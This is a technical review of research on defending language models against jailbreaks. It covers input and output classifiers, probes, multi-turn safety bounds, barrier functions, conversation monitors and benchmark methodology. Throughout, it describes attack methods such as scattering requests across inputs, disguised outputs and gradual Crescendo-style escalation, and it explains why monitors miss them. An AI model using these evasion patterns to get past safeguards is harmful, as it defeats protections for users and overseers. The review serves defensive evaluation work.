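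About 183 active human participants had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. No valid report showed answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One report seemed to, but a bug had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier triggered. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for deployment. The later version, used for the 10,000 attempts, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

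Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. Some attacks scattered a request across a long input, and the input classifier failed to recognise it. Others produced outputs whose meaning was clear only alongside the input, which the output classifier never read. Such attacks can make the model much less capable. Two that combined scattering with disguised output reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The researchers were not much reassured by this, because the loss varied so much between attacks that attackers could probably find methods with a smaller one.

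In January 2026, they described a replacement, the exchange classifier. It reads the input first, then checks the output along with the input after each batch of tokens. They later reduced the compute it needs in two steps. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

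| Design | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% |

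The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the separate classifiers, but reading the input and output together may be only part of the reason. The old output classifier was a smaller model, which is why the new system took 50% more compute to run. The two systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. A large output classifier that couldn't read the input would have made a better comparison.

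The counts are also small, with 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems. If both systems were equally vulnerable and queries were independent, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen about 25% of the time. The known attacks against separate checks are therefore stronger evidence for reading both sides together than the measured rates are.

The last design uses a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe runs on every conversation and flags about 5.5% of traffic for a separate classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average in operation, so that a single odd token would not cause a false alarm.

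They also changed the training to deal with the harmless opening that two responses share. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, the error at that token has weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can give a harmless opening a low score even when the response later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm ends the response.

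In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which its verdicts did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, but it does not prove that the system is safe. Even if the 198,000 queries were independent draws, one success would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 24 per million, higher than the rate measured for the original design. The researchers had also changed the rewards and replaced half of the target questions before testing the last two designs.

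Bounty programmes can miss attacks that more determined people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The probe requires access to the guarded model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model from someone else usually can't use it. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier triggered at any point in the response. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate, since the classifier may have triggered too late in some cases.

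## Can a guarantee for one turn be extended to a whole conversation?

A guard can do well on single exchanges and still fail over a long conversation, because every turn is another chance to make a mistake. If a developer knows how likely each turn is to stay safe, a short calculation gives a lower limit on the probability that the whole conversation stays safe. This limit falls quickly as the conversation gets longer.

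### Multiplying over turns

Let the state of a conversation be everything so far that affects what happens next. Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the attacker sends, the next state is also safe with probability at least $p$. Let $E_t$ be the event that the state after turn $t$ is safe. Then

$$\Pr[E_1,\dots,E_k] = \prod_{t=1}^{k}\Pr[E_t \mid E_1,\dots,E_{t-1}] \ge p^k.$$

Every factor in the product is at least $p$, because $p$ is the lower bound for the worst message in the worst safe state. The turns don't have to be independent, and the attacker can be adaptive.

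With $p = 0.95$, the limit is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A developer who wants at least 90% of attacked conversations to stay safe can allow only two turns. Allowing 20 would require a $p$ of at least 0.9947, or at most about one failure in 190 turns.

Liu and colleagues prove that no better limit holds for all systems, so improving on it requires knowing more about the system. Their example is a system with no memory, where each turn is safe with probability $p$ whatever the attacker sends. The chance that all $k$ turns are safe is then exactly $p^k$.

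### Every safe state counts

A tester who sends each harmful request in a fresh conversation measures safety only on the first turn. Suppose a model stays safe with probability 0.99 on each of the first three turns, but only 0.80 on the fourth and fifth, because the earlier turns have changed the context. It stays safe through all five turns with probability $0.99^3 \times 0.80^2 = 0.62$. The tester would calculate $0.99^5 = 0.95$ by assuming that every turn is as safe as the first.

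Real models seem to have this problem. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports safety scores that held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that models often refused a harmful question on its own but were more likely to answer it among other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier turns could also make an answer more harmful by clarifying what a vague later question was about.

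This makes $p$ very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that one state meets the 0.9947 target, a tester needs 569 independent trials without a failure, and the result holds only for messages drawn from one fixed distribution. The tester would have to repeat this for every other safe state an attacker could reach. Certificates for single prompts don't solve this, since each covers only limited changes to one prompt.

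### Modes and margins

Liu and colleagues' Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR) framework models a conversation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with an attacker added. They represent the state by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the dialogue so far is about. At each turn, the attacker picks a message close to some reference message, the model samples a reply, and the message and reply determine the next state. Part of the embedding space counts as unsafe, and a state's safety margin is its distance from that part.

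The framework divides the safe states into modes, which are clusters of similar conversations. Within each mode, it uses the worst-case probability that a turn stays both safe and in the mode. For a turn that changes mode, it uses the worst-case probability that the turn is safe. If these are at least $1-\delta$ and $\gamma$, the modes don't overlap, and the conversation changes mode at most $\tau$ times, the bound is

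$$(1-\delta)^{k-\tau}\,\gamma^{\tau}.$$

Liu and colleagues give an example with 20 turns, three changes of mode, $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.7$. The mode bound is 0.24, twice the 0.12 that the simple bound gives with $p = 0.9$. These values are inconsistent, and the example understates how much modes help. Since $p$ covers every message, including those that change the mode, a $p$ of 0.9 means that changes of mode are also at least 90% safe, and the mode bound rises to 0.52. If some change of mode is only 70% safe, $p$ is at most 0.7 and the simple bound falls to 0.0008.

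But the attacker has a lot of control over how often the conversation changes mode. If the attacker can change it at every turn, the bound with $\gamma = 0.7$ is $0.7^{20}$, or 0.0008 again. The general theorem accounts for this by assuming the worst possible sequence of modes, so the method helps only if something limits which sequences can occur.

The other structural property is safety persistence. A system has $(\alpha,\beta)$-persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next state is safe and keeps at least $1-\alpha$ of the previous margin. With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the new margin must be at least 80% of the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove that the conversation then stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $\beta^k$, and they say this improves on $p^k$ when $\beta > p$.

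Their algorithm estimates all these probabilities by sampling, finds the worst route through the modes by dynamic programming, and combines the result with $\beta$. Its output is the larger of this combined bound and $\beta^k$. These are some of the results, for models that have all been superseded:

| Model | Turns | Simple bound, $p^k$ | MTCR bound | Conversations that stayed safe in an escalation test |
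|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

Even at face value, these guarantees are weak. The best one allows 45% of attacked conversations with GPT-4o to fail within five turns, and the bound for LLaMA-2 at 20 turns guarantees almost nothing.

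### Persistence cannot beat the simple bound

The condition $\beta > p$ is impossible. If a turn stays safe and keeps its margin, it has stayed safe. For every safe state and every permitted message,

$$\beta \le \Pr[\text{safe and margin kept}] \le \Pr[\text{safe}],$$

and $p$ is the smallest value that the right-hand side can take, so $\beta \le p$. If 90 of 100 attacked turns stay safe, at most 90 can stay safe and also keep their margin. The theorem that gives $\beta^k$ is correct, but $\beta^k$ is never larger than $p^k$.

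In one example, Liu and colleagues compare $\beta = 0.98$ with $p = 0.9$ and conclude that persistence extends a 90% guarantee from one turn to five, but no system can have both values. They also present modes and persistence as ways to avoid exponential decay, even though $\beta^k$ decays exponentially whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

They cite the results as support for persistence, because the bounds of better-aligned models fall more slowly. GPT-4o keeps 58% of its five-turn bound at ten turns, while Vicuna keeps 29%. But $p^k$ also falls more slowly when $p$ is higher, so this pattern would appear even without persistence.

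A different theorem might make good use of the margin. If states far from the unsafe region were much safer than states near it, a limit on how fast the margin shrinks would protect the early turns. The definition of persistence can't capture this because it uses the same $\beta$ for every margin.

The combined bound has a related problem. Let $\rho_j$ be the within-mode probability for mode $j$, $n_j$ the number of turns spent in it, and $\rho^{\text{tr}}$ the probability for each change of mode. The $n_j$ add up to $k-\tau$, so for any route

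$$\beta^k \prod_j \left(\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}\right)^{n_j} \prod \rho^{\text{tr}} = \beta^{\tau}\prod_j \rho_j^{\,n_j} \prod \rho^{\text{tr}}.$$

The right-hand side is the mode bound multiplied by $\beta^\tau$. Since $\beta^\tau$ is at most 1, the combined bound can't exceed the mode bound. But for LLaMA-2 at five turns, the paper reports a combined bound of 0.36 and a mode bound of 0.34, and the combined bound is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns. These numbers can't all come from the stated formulas with the same parameters.

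The algorithm as printed also mistakenly gives a value of 0 to every mode that doesn't contain the starting state, and later takes the minimum over all modes. With four modes that don't overlap, the combined bound is therefore always 0. Starting these modes' values at infinity instead of 0 would fix this, but not the problem with $\beta$.

### Averages in place of worst cases

For LLaMA-2, the experiments give $\beta = 0.79$ and $p = 0.78$, although $\beta$ can't be larger than $p$. The discrepancy probably arises because $\beta$ is estimated as an average, the share of sampled turns that meet the condition, while the definition requires the worst case. Liu and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval, which allows for an unlucky sample but not for an attacker who looks for the worst state and message.

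The paper could in principle have derived persistence from assumptions about how smoothly the state changes, but it says this gives $\beta = 0$ in many practical settings, so it uses sampling instead.

The estimates of within-mode safety have the same weakness. Each is the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts, with at most five characters changed in each. A 60-character prompt has about 53 trillion versions with exactly five characters replaced, even if only 25 alternatives are allowed for each, so the average over 100 random versions is little evidence about the worst one. The simple bound in the table is therefore a certificate only if its $p$ is a worst case, and this kind of sampling can't show that it is.

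The modes come from 500 safe conversations, so a conversation under attack may not resemble any of them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe state, but they set each cluster's boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre, which leaves about a tenth of the cluster's own conversations outside it.

The bound varies considerably with the settings. For LLaMA-2 at five turns, the reported bound was 0.49 with three permitted edits, 0.36 with five and 0.24 with seven. Using eight modes instead of four lowered the bound from 0.36 to 0.25, partly because the modes began to overlap.

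An attacker who rewrites a sentence makes far more than five edits, so the certificate doesn't apply. In the escalation test, conversations moved gradually from harmless topics to a harmful request, and more of them stayed safe than the bound required. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the framework captures something more general, but they state clearly that the result is not a formal guarantee.

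The test is weak evidence even for that. None of its attacks pushed safety below the bound, but a different attack still might. The test also used fixed templates that imitate Crescendo, an adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues describe these templates as weaker than the original Crescendo, for which they cite a success rate close to 100% in under ten turns against deployed models.

### Certifying a sample of conversations

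Wang and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one trial, so they don't have to multiply probabilities across turns. They choose a rule for generating conversations, run 50 conversations of five turns each, and count how many produce a catastrophic answer. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate under that rule.

The rule for choosing the next question can depend on the model's earlier replies. In one version, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal. Messages within a conversation are then dependent, but the 50 conversations are still independent draws from one distribution, so the statistics are valid. Changing the model changes that distribution, so the certificate no longer applies.

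The researchers repeated this for 28 harmful goals in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. With the rule that reacts to refusals, the median interval endpoints were:

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

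Newer models have replaced most of these. The figures describe a typical goal, and taking the median of interval endpoints does not produce a confidence interval.

The 7.1% upper limit for Nova Premier comes from 50 conversations with no failures. That sample is large enough to identify a very unsafe model, but too small to certify that a model is very safe. Lowering the limit below 1% would take 368 conversations without a failure. A one-sided 95% limit would require 299, but a two-sided interval requires more because it allows only 2.5% error at each end.

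The interval depends heavily on the choice of rule. When the researchers drew questions at random and sometimes added known jailbreak text, the cybercrime interval rose to 72.1–93.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and fell to 2.8–20.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker can choose whichever rule works best on a given model.

The lower end of the interval is therefore more useful than the upper end. If one way of attacking a model succeeds at least 72% of the time, the best attack must do at least as well, so the lower end also holds for the worst case. The upper end does not, because another attack could succeed more often. So Wang and colleagues can prove that a model is dangerous under attack, but not that it is safe against attackers who use other strategies.

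Wang and colleagues also compare their results with the failure rate on single questions. For Claude Sonnet 4 in cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 95 of 160 cases. Some of this gap is expected because a five-question conversation has five chances to fail. If each question failed 10% of the time independently, 41% of these conversations would contain a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are not directly comparable. Their examples of questions that a model refused when asked alone but answered during a conversation are better evidence that the conversation itself contributes to failures.

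### Trying to make every turn safe

If $p$ were exactly 1, $p^k$ would stay at 1 however long the conversation lasted. Barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and other machines in a safe region, are attractive because they aim for this kind of guarantee. A barrier function assigns a number to each state. Engineers try to show that the number is negative now and that no permitted next step can make it positive, which means the system never leaves the safe region.

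Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply this idea to conversations. One neural network keeps a running state $x$, which it updates with an embedding of each new user message $u$. Another computes $h(x,u)$, the predicted probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the likeliest safe label. The neural barrier function is

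$$\phi(x) = \max_{u \in U} h(x,u) + \eta,$$

where $U$ contains all reasonable next messages and $\eta$ is an optional safety margin. If $\phi(x)$ is negative, the predictor expects a safe reply to any of them. The theorem says that the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, $\phi$ is negative and would remain negative after the worst possible next message.

Nobody can list every reasonable next message, so Hu and colleagues can't compute the maximum. They train on messages from four known attack methods and assume each message is the worst possible one for both the current turn and the next. The proof also assumes the predictor makes no mistakes, because it treats a reply as safe whenever the predictor labels it safe.

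The running state depends on what the user has said but not on the model's actual replies. Hu and colleagues assume that replies to the same messages have consistent embeddings. They trained the barrier on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and then used it to protect other models, whose replies may be quite different.

In operation, the system calculates $h(x,u)$ for the message that has arrived and blocks it if $h(x,u) + \eta \ge 0$. It does not search for the worst next message. *TRACE* also ran the released version as a filter on each turn. The result is a small stateful guard that can be useful, but the theorem doesn't certify it.

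On GPT-5, the guard cut the success rates of three attack methods from 32.5–35.5% to 4–15%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut one method's success rate from 54% to 11%, but another's only from 37% to 30%. The training data had included all three methods. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues left two of the methods out of training. The barrier still cut those methods' success rates from 42.5% to 17.5% and from 40.5% to 15%, so it had evidently learned more than how to recognise particular attacks.

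The strict setting, $\eta = 0.001$, lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 87.0% to 62.7%, because blocked answers counted as wrong. With $\eta = 0$, the score was 85.1%, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 26% at the strict setting and 56.5% with no barrier. On GPT-5, the barrier also raised the refusal rate on a test of excessive caution from 5.2% to 12.2%.

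*BarrierSteer* (2026) later moved the barrier inside the model. It uses classifiers of the model's internal activity as barriers and steers that activity towards regions they have been trained to classify as safe. In one experiment, replacing the neural barriers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output. The paper lists making learned barriers more robust as future work.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the original barrier. Its benchmark has 10,389 attacks, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The barrier reduced the attacks' success rate on a single attempt from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini, and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. These are substantial reductions, but both rates would have been zero if the theorem's conditions had held. In a four-turn conversation, a 19.4% failure rate corresponds to staying safe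 on about 95% of turns.

The true rates could be higher. Llama Guard, which classified the undefended conversations, matched human reviewers' labels on 79% of a sample of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, and every mismatch was a harmful reply that it had missed. Song and colleagues also wrote the attacks in advance, so the attacks could not change when the barrier blocked a message.

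## How much do tested defences weaken over several turns?

In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo, an automated attack that spreads the attacker's intent over a conversation so that no single message states it. That year, Li, Han and colleagues had people attack defended models over several turns, and defences with low attack success rates on single prompts failed. Researchers still test models on the study's 537 conversations.

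These results don't show why the defences weaken. A conversation builds up context, which may make the model more likely to comply, but it also gives the attacker more attempts. If the extra attempts explain most of the loss, testers can find it by repeating single prompts, but if context does, they have to test whole conversations.

### One prompt or four turns

In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues gave each of six open models 100 single-turn jailbreak prompts with no defence in place. They also ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model, spreading the harmful intent over the turns, with a monitor running. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the model had complied.

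| Model | Single prompts | Four-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |

Having four chances instead of one could explain the increase for OLMo, but not for DeepSeek. With no failures in 100 prompts, the true failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. At a 3% rate, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed about 11% of the time, which is above OLMo's 5% but far below DeepSeek's 75.7%.

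The two tests used different prompts, so the difference may still come from the prompts and not the turns. Pratap and colleagues say the two columns are not comparable. They also ran no conversations without the monitor, so the figures don't show how much protection it gave.

It probably gave very little. The monitor used CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. After each turn $i$, it adds the new evidence of an attack, $\ell_i$, to a running total that can't fall below zero:

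$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $G_i$ reaches a threshold. When false alarms must be very rare, no other rule with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting an attack, provided that the evidence is positive on average once the attack has begun. In these conversations each message looked harmless, so the evidence did not build up, and the monitor flagged only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12.1%). Even if all 306 alarms had come in time, 37% of the conversations would still have ended in a jailbreak.

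The monitor also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but the conversations seem to have been failed attacks, so many of the alarms may have been justified. The results combine two ways of scoring messages, one of which relied only on keywords. An earlier study of this kind of monitor reported a 93% success rate on attacks whose individual steps looked more suspicious.

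### When conversations look safer

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, compared 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all of them. These are some of the success rates, mostly for models that newer ones have replaced:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
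| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded 63.6% of the time with single prompts and 28.9% of the time in conversations. This means that the single prompts in this test were better attacks on Nova Lite than the conversations were. Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The drop can't mean that Nova Lite is harder to attack in conversation, because an attacker who has several turns can always stop after the first. The best multi-turn attack must therefore do at least as well as the best single prompt.

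The same problem affects the models that did worse in conversation. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point increase, for example, may come from the choice of attacks, and Conley and Chang say that their comparison is not causal. The two Grok rows are easier to interpret because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn attack success rate.

### Turns or attempts?

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

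$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 5\%$, this is 40% after ten attempts. (The $p^k$ bound in the previous section is the same calculation from the defender's side.) So a tester who compares one prompt with a ten-turn conversation could see the success rate rise from 5% to 40% even if the model had no memory of earlier turns.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. A judge based on a newer model found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of them.

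If every request were equally hard, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would mean that each attempt succeeds about 0.7% of the time. At that rate, a test with one attempt at each of 50 requests would record no successes about 70% of the time.

But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge's mistakes accumulate too. If the model always refused but the judge mistook 0.7% of refusals for harmful answers, the judge would still report a success for about half of the requests after scoring all 100 responses to each request. Some responses in this experiment were incoherent or irrelevant, so the 50% figure may be too high.

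Two other studies suggest that later turns sometimes add little. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker and gave it up to five turns against each of four models. The median success came on the first turn, and the mean was between turns 1.20 and 1.37. However, the training gave a larger reward for earlier success, so the attacker had learned to succeed early. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) studied attacks by one AI agent on another and compared attackers trained with one turn and with up to three. Their peak success rates on the hardest tasks were 73.1% and 77.4% respectively. The single-turn attacker could write longer messages but ended up using only about 70 tokens.

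The MultiBreak benchmark provides some evidence on the other side. Song and colleagues found that some kinds of harmful request that seemed to pose little risk as single prompts succeeded much more often over several turns. They tried each prompt and conversation only once, so repeated attempts don't explain the difference. But they built the benchmark by keeping conversations that had already succeeded against a group of models. The single prompts didn't go through the same selection, so the comparison favours the conversations.

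### Search budgets and judges

Published success rates for multi-turn attacks are hard to compare even with each other. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks on 159 harmful goals under common conditions. They first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed.

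These are the results for GPT-5, since superseded:

| Attack | Original settings and judge | Limited search | Three judges agree | Limited search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

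Crescendo moved from last place to second without improving, because the other attacks had relied on more search or a more lenient judge. FITD fell from second place to last, almost entirely because of the stricter judging. Requiring three judges to agree may undercount real successes, since a harmful answer is not counted if even one judge mistakenly rejects it. Still, a 71% failure rate for GPT-5 is hard to believe when all three judges agreed that it failed only 12% of the time.

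Under the strict conditions, the multi-turn attack Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of goals against GPT-4o and 63.5% against Llama 3 70B. Zhang and colleagues did not include single-turn attacks, so their results show the effects of search and judging but can't show how much using several turns adds.

In one experiment, they replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with methods from the other attacks, and its success rate fell substantially. In Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks under strict conditions, the attacker writes each message after reading the model's previous replies, while in the other three the attacker plans the messages in advance. This suggests that attackers benefit from learning during a conversation, although the methods also differ in other ways.

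### How much of the conversation does an attack need?

An attacker might learn from earlier turns without needing the model to remember them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* by removing the earliest messages from attacks that had worked. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies.

Let $v_j$ be the attack's score at turn $j$, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score when only the last $k$ messages remain. The effective horizon is the smallest $k$ for which

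$$\tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowed loss. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack are enough, the effective horizon is 2.

For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the full length, so about half of the messages were enough. The average for two-turn attacks was 73% with X-Teaming and 68% with another method, TROJail. A two-turn attack can only score 50% or 100%, so 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks worked with the last message alone.

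Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to discover what to ask later. In that case, the early turns helped the attacker search, and the model's memory of them contributed little. The method may also underestimate how much history an attack needs. Each shortened version is a new attempt, and the definition takes the shortest one that works, so a chance success can make earlier messages look unnecessary.

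Most of the longer attacks still needed more than one message, so neither extra attempts nor accumulated context seems to fully explain why defences weaken over several turns.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

To isolate the effect of spreading an attack over several turns, a tester has to use the same model, settings and harmful goals in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Each attacker should get the same number of replies from the model, and one judge should apply the same standard to both tests. The tester also has to choose the attacks in the same way, and so can't compare ordinary prompts with conversations picked because they succeeded.

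Even then, a conversation differs from repeated prompts in two ways, because the attacker can learn from the replies and the model can see the earlier turns. With ten replies each, three attackers would separate these effects:

| Attacker | Learns from earlier replies | Model sees earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one prompt in ten new conversations | No | No |
| Rewrites the prompt for each new conversation | Yes | No |
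| Continues a single conversation | Yes | Yes |

If an attacker succeeds more often by continuing a conversation than by rewriting the prompt and starting a new one, the accumulated context is weakening the model's defences. If both methods work equally well, a developer could find the same failures without testing long conversations.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a protocol close to this. It allows each multi-turn attack one attempt of at most five turns, and adjusts the single-turn attacks so that they send the model roughly as many requests. One single-turn attack rewrites its prompt up to five times, and the model sees none of the earlier versions. The attacks can still differ in effort, because some use far more computation to write each message.

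Such matching is not yet standard. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and reported that organisations use different attempt limits, judges and threat models, so their results are hard to compare. They recommend that testers set the number of attempts before they start.

### Detecting intent in a dialogue

A guard that reads earlier messages has more evidence, so one might expect it to detect more attacks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, a detector that examines the protected model itself. GradSafe calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply with a request. It then measures how closely this matches the average direction $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ for known harmful requests:

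$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla L(x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Sheta and colleagues applied this score to windows of one or more user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation. They compared the 537 human-written attacks from 2024 with 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. They also ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful goals. It succeeded on 149, and the other 51 runs stopped because of a technical error.

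The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen WildChat conversation. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

| User messages in each window | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.502 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.305 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 |

More context made detection worse, and Sheta and colleagues suggest this is because harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. The drop doesn't seem to be a general rule, because on Qwen2.5 7B the detector worked best with the full history, although it still scored only 0.591.

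With windows of three messages, the detector scored successful Crescendo attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were neutral in tone, and the harmful text appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't process. A larger window of user messages can't fix that. Anthropic's exchange classifier processes the input and output together, so it would at least receive the harmful text.

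The detector's measured performance also depends heavily on which harmless conversations are used to test it. When Sheta and colleagues used 183 invented conversations in place of real ones, the detector scored 0.984 with three-message windows. The threshold that worked best on that data flagged 8.7% of the invented conversations but 90.9% of the real ones. Length may explain part of this difference, because the invented conversations mostly had two turns and longer ones give the detector more chances to produce a high score. Some of the real conversations also contained jailbreak attempts, which makes the detector look somewhat worse than it is.

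With single-message windows and a threshold that flagged 10% of the real conversations, the detector caught 51% of the human-written attacks. Few operators could accept flagging that many real conversations or missing that many attacks.

### Models of late 2026

Wei and colleagues tested several recent models with X-Teaming for five turns, then continued the failed attacks in the same conversations for five more. The extra turns raised the attack success rate from 13.8% to 22.0% on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 23.9% to 34.0% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

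If the extra five turns had been an independent second attempt with the same chance of success, the totals would have been 25.7%, 42.1% and 71.4%. The measured totals were all lower, probably because attacks on the easier goals had already succeeded and the harder goals remained. A tester therefore can't predict the result of a longer test from the average success rate in a short one by assuming that attempts are independent.

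Developers also report multi-turn results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Single-turn and multi-turn results can thus change differently from one release to the next, as they did across Cisco's 15 models. Multi-turn results also stayed roughly the same in Anthropic's earlier releases that year. Anthropic describes the multi-turn behaviour of Opus 5 as in line with that of Opus 4.8, and found Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation.

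OpenAI reports a larger change. It says jailbreaks work much less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement extends to longer interactions. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

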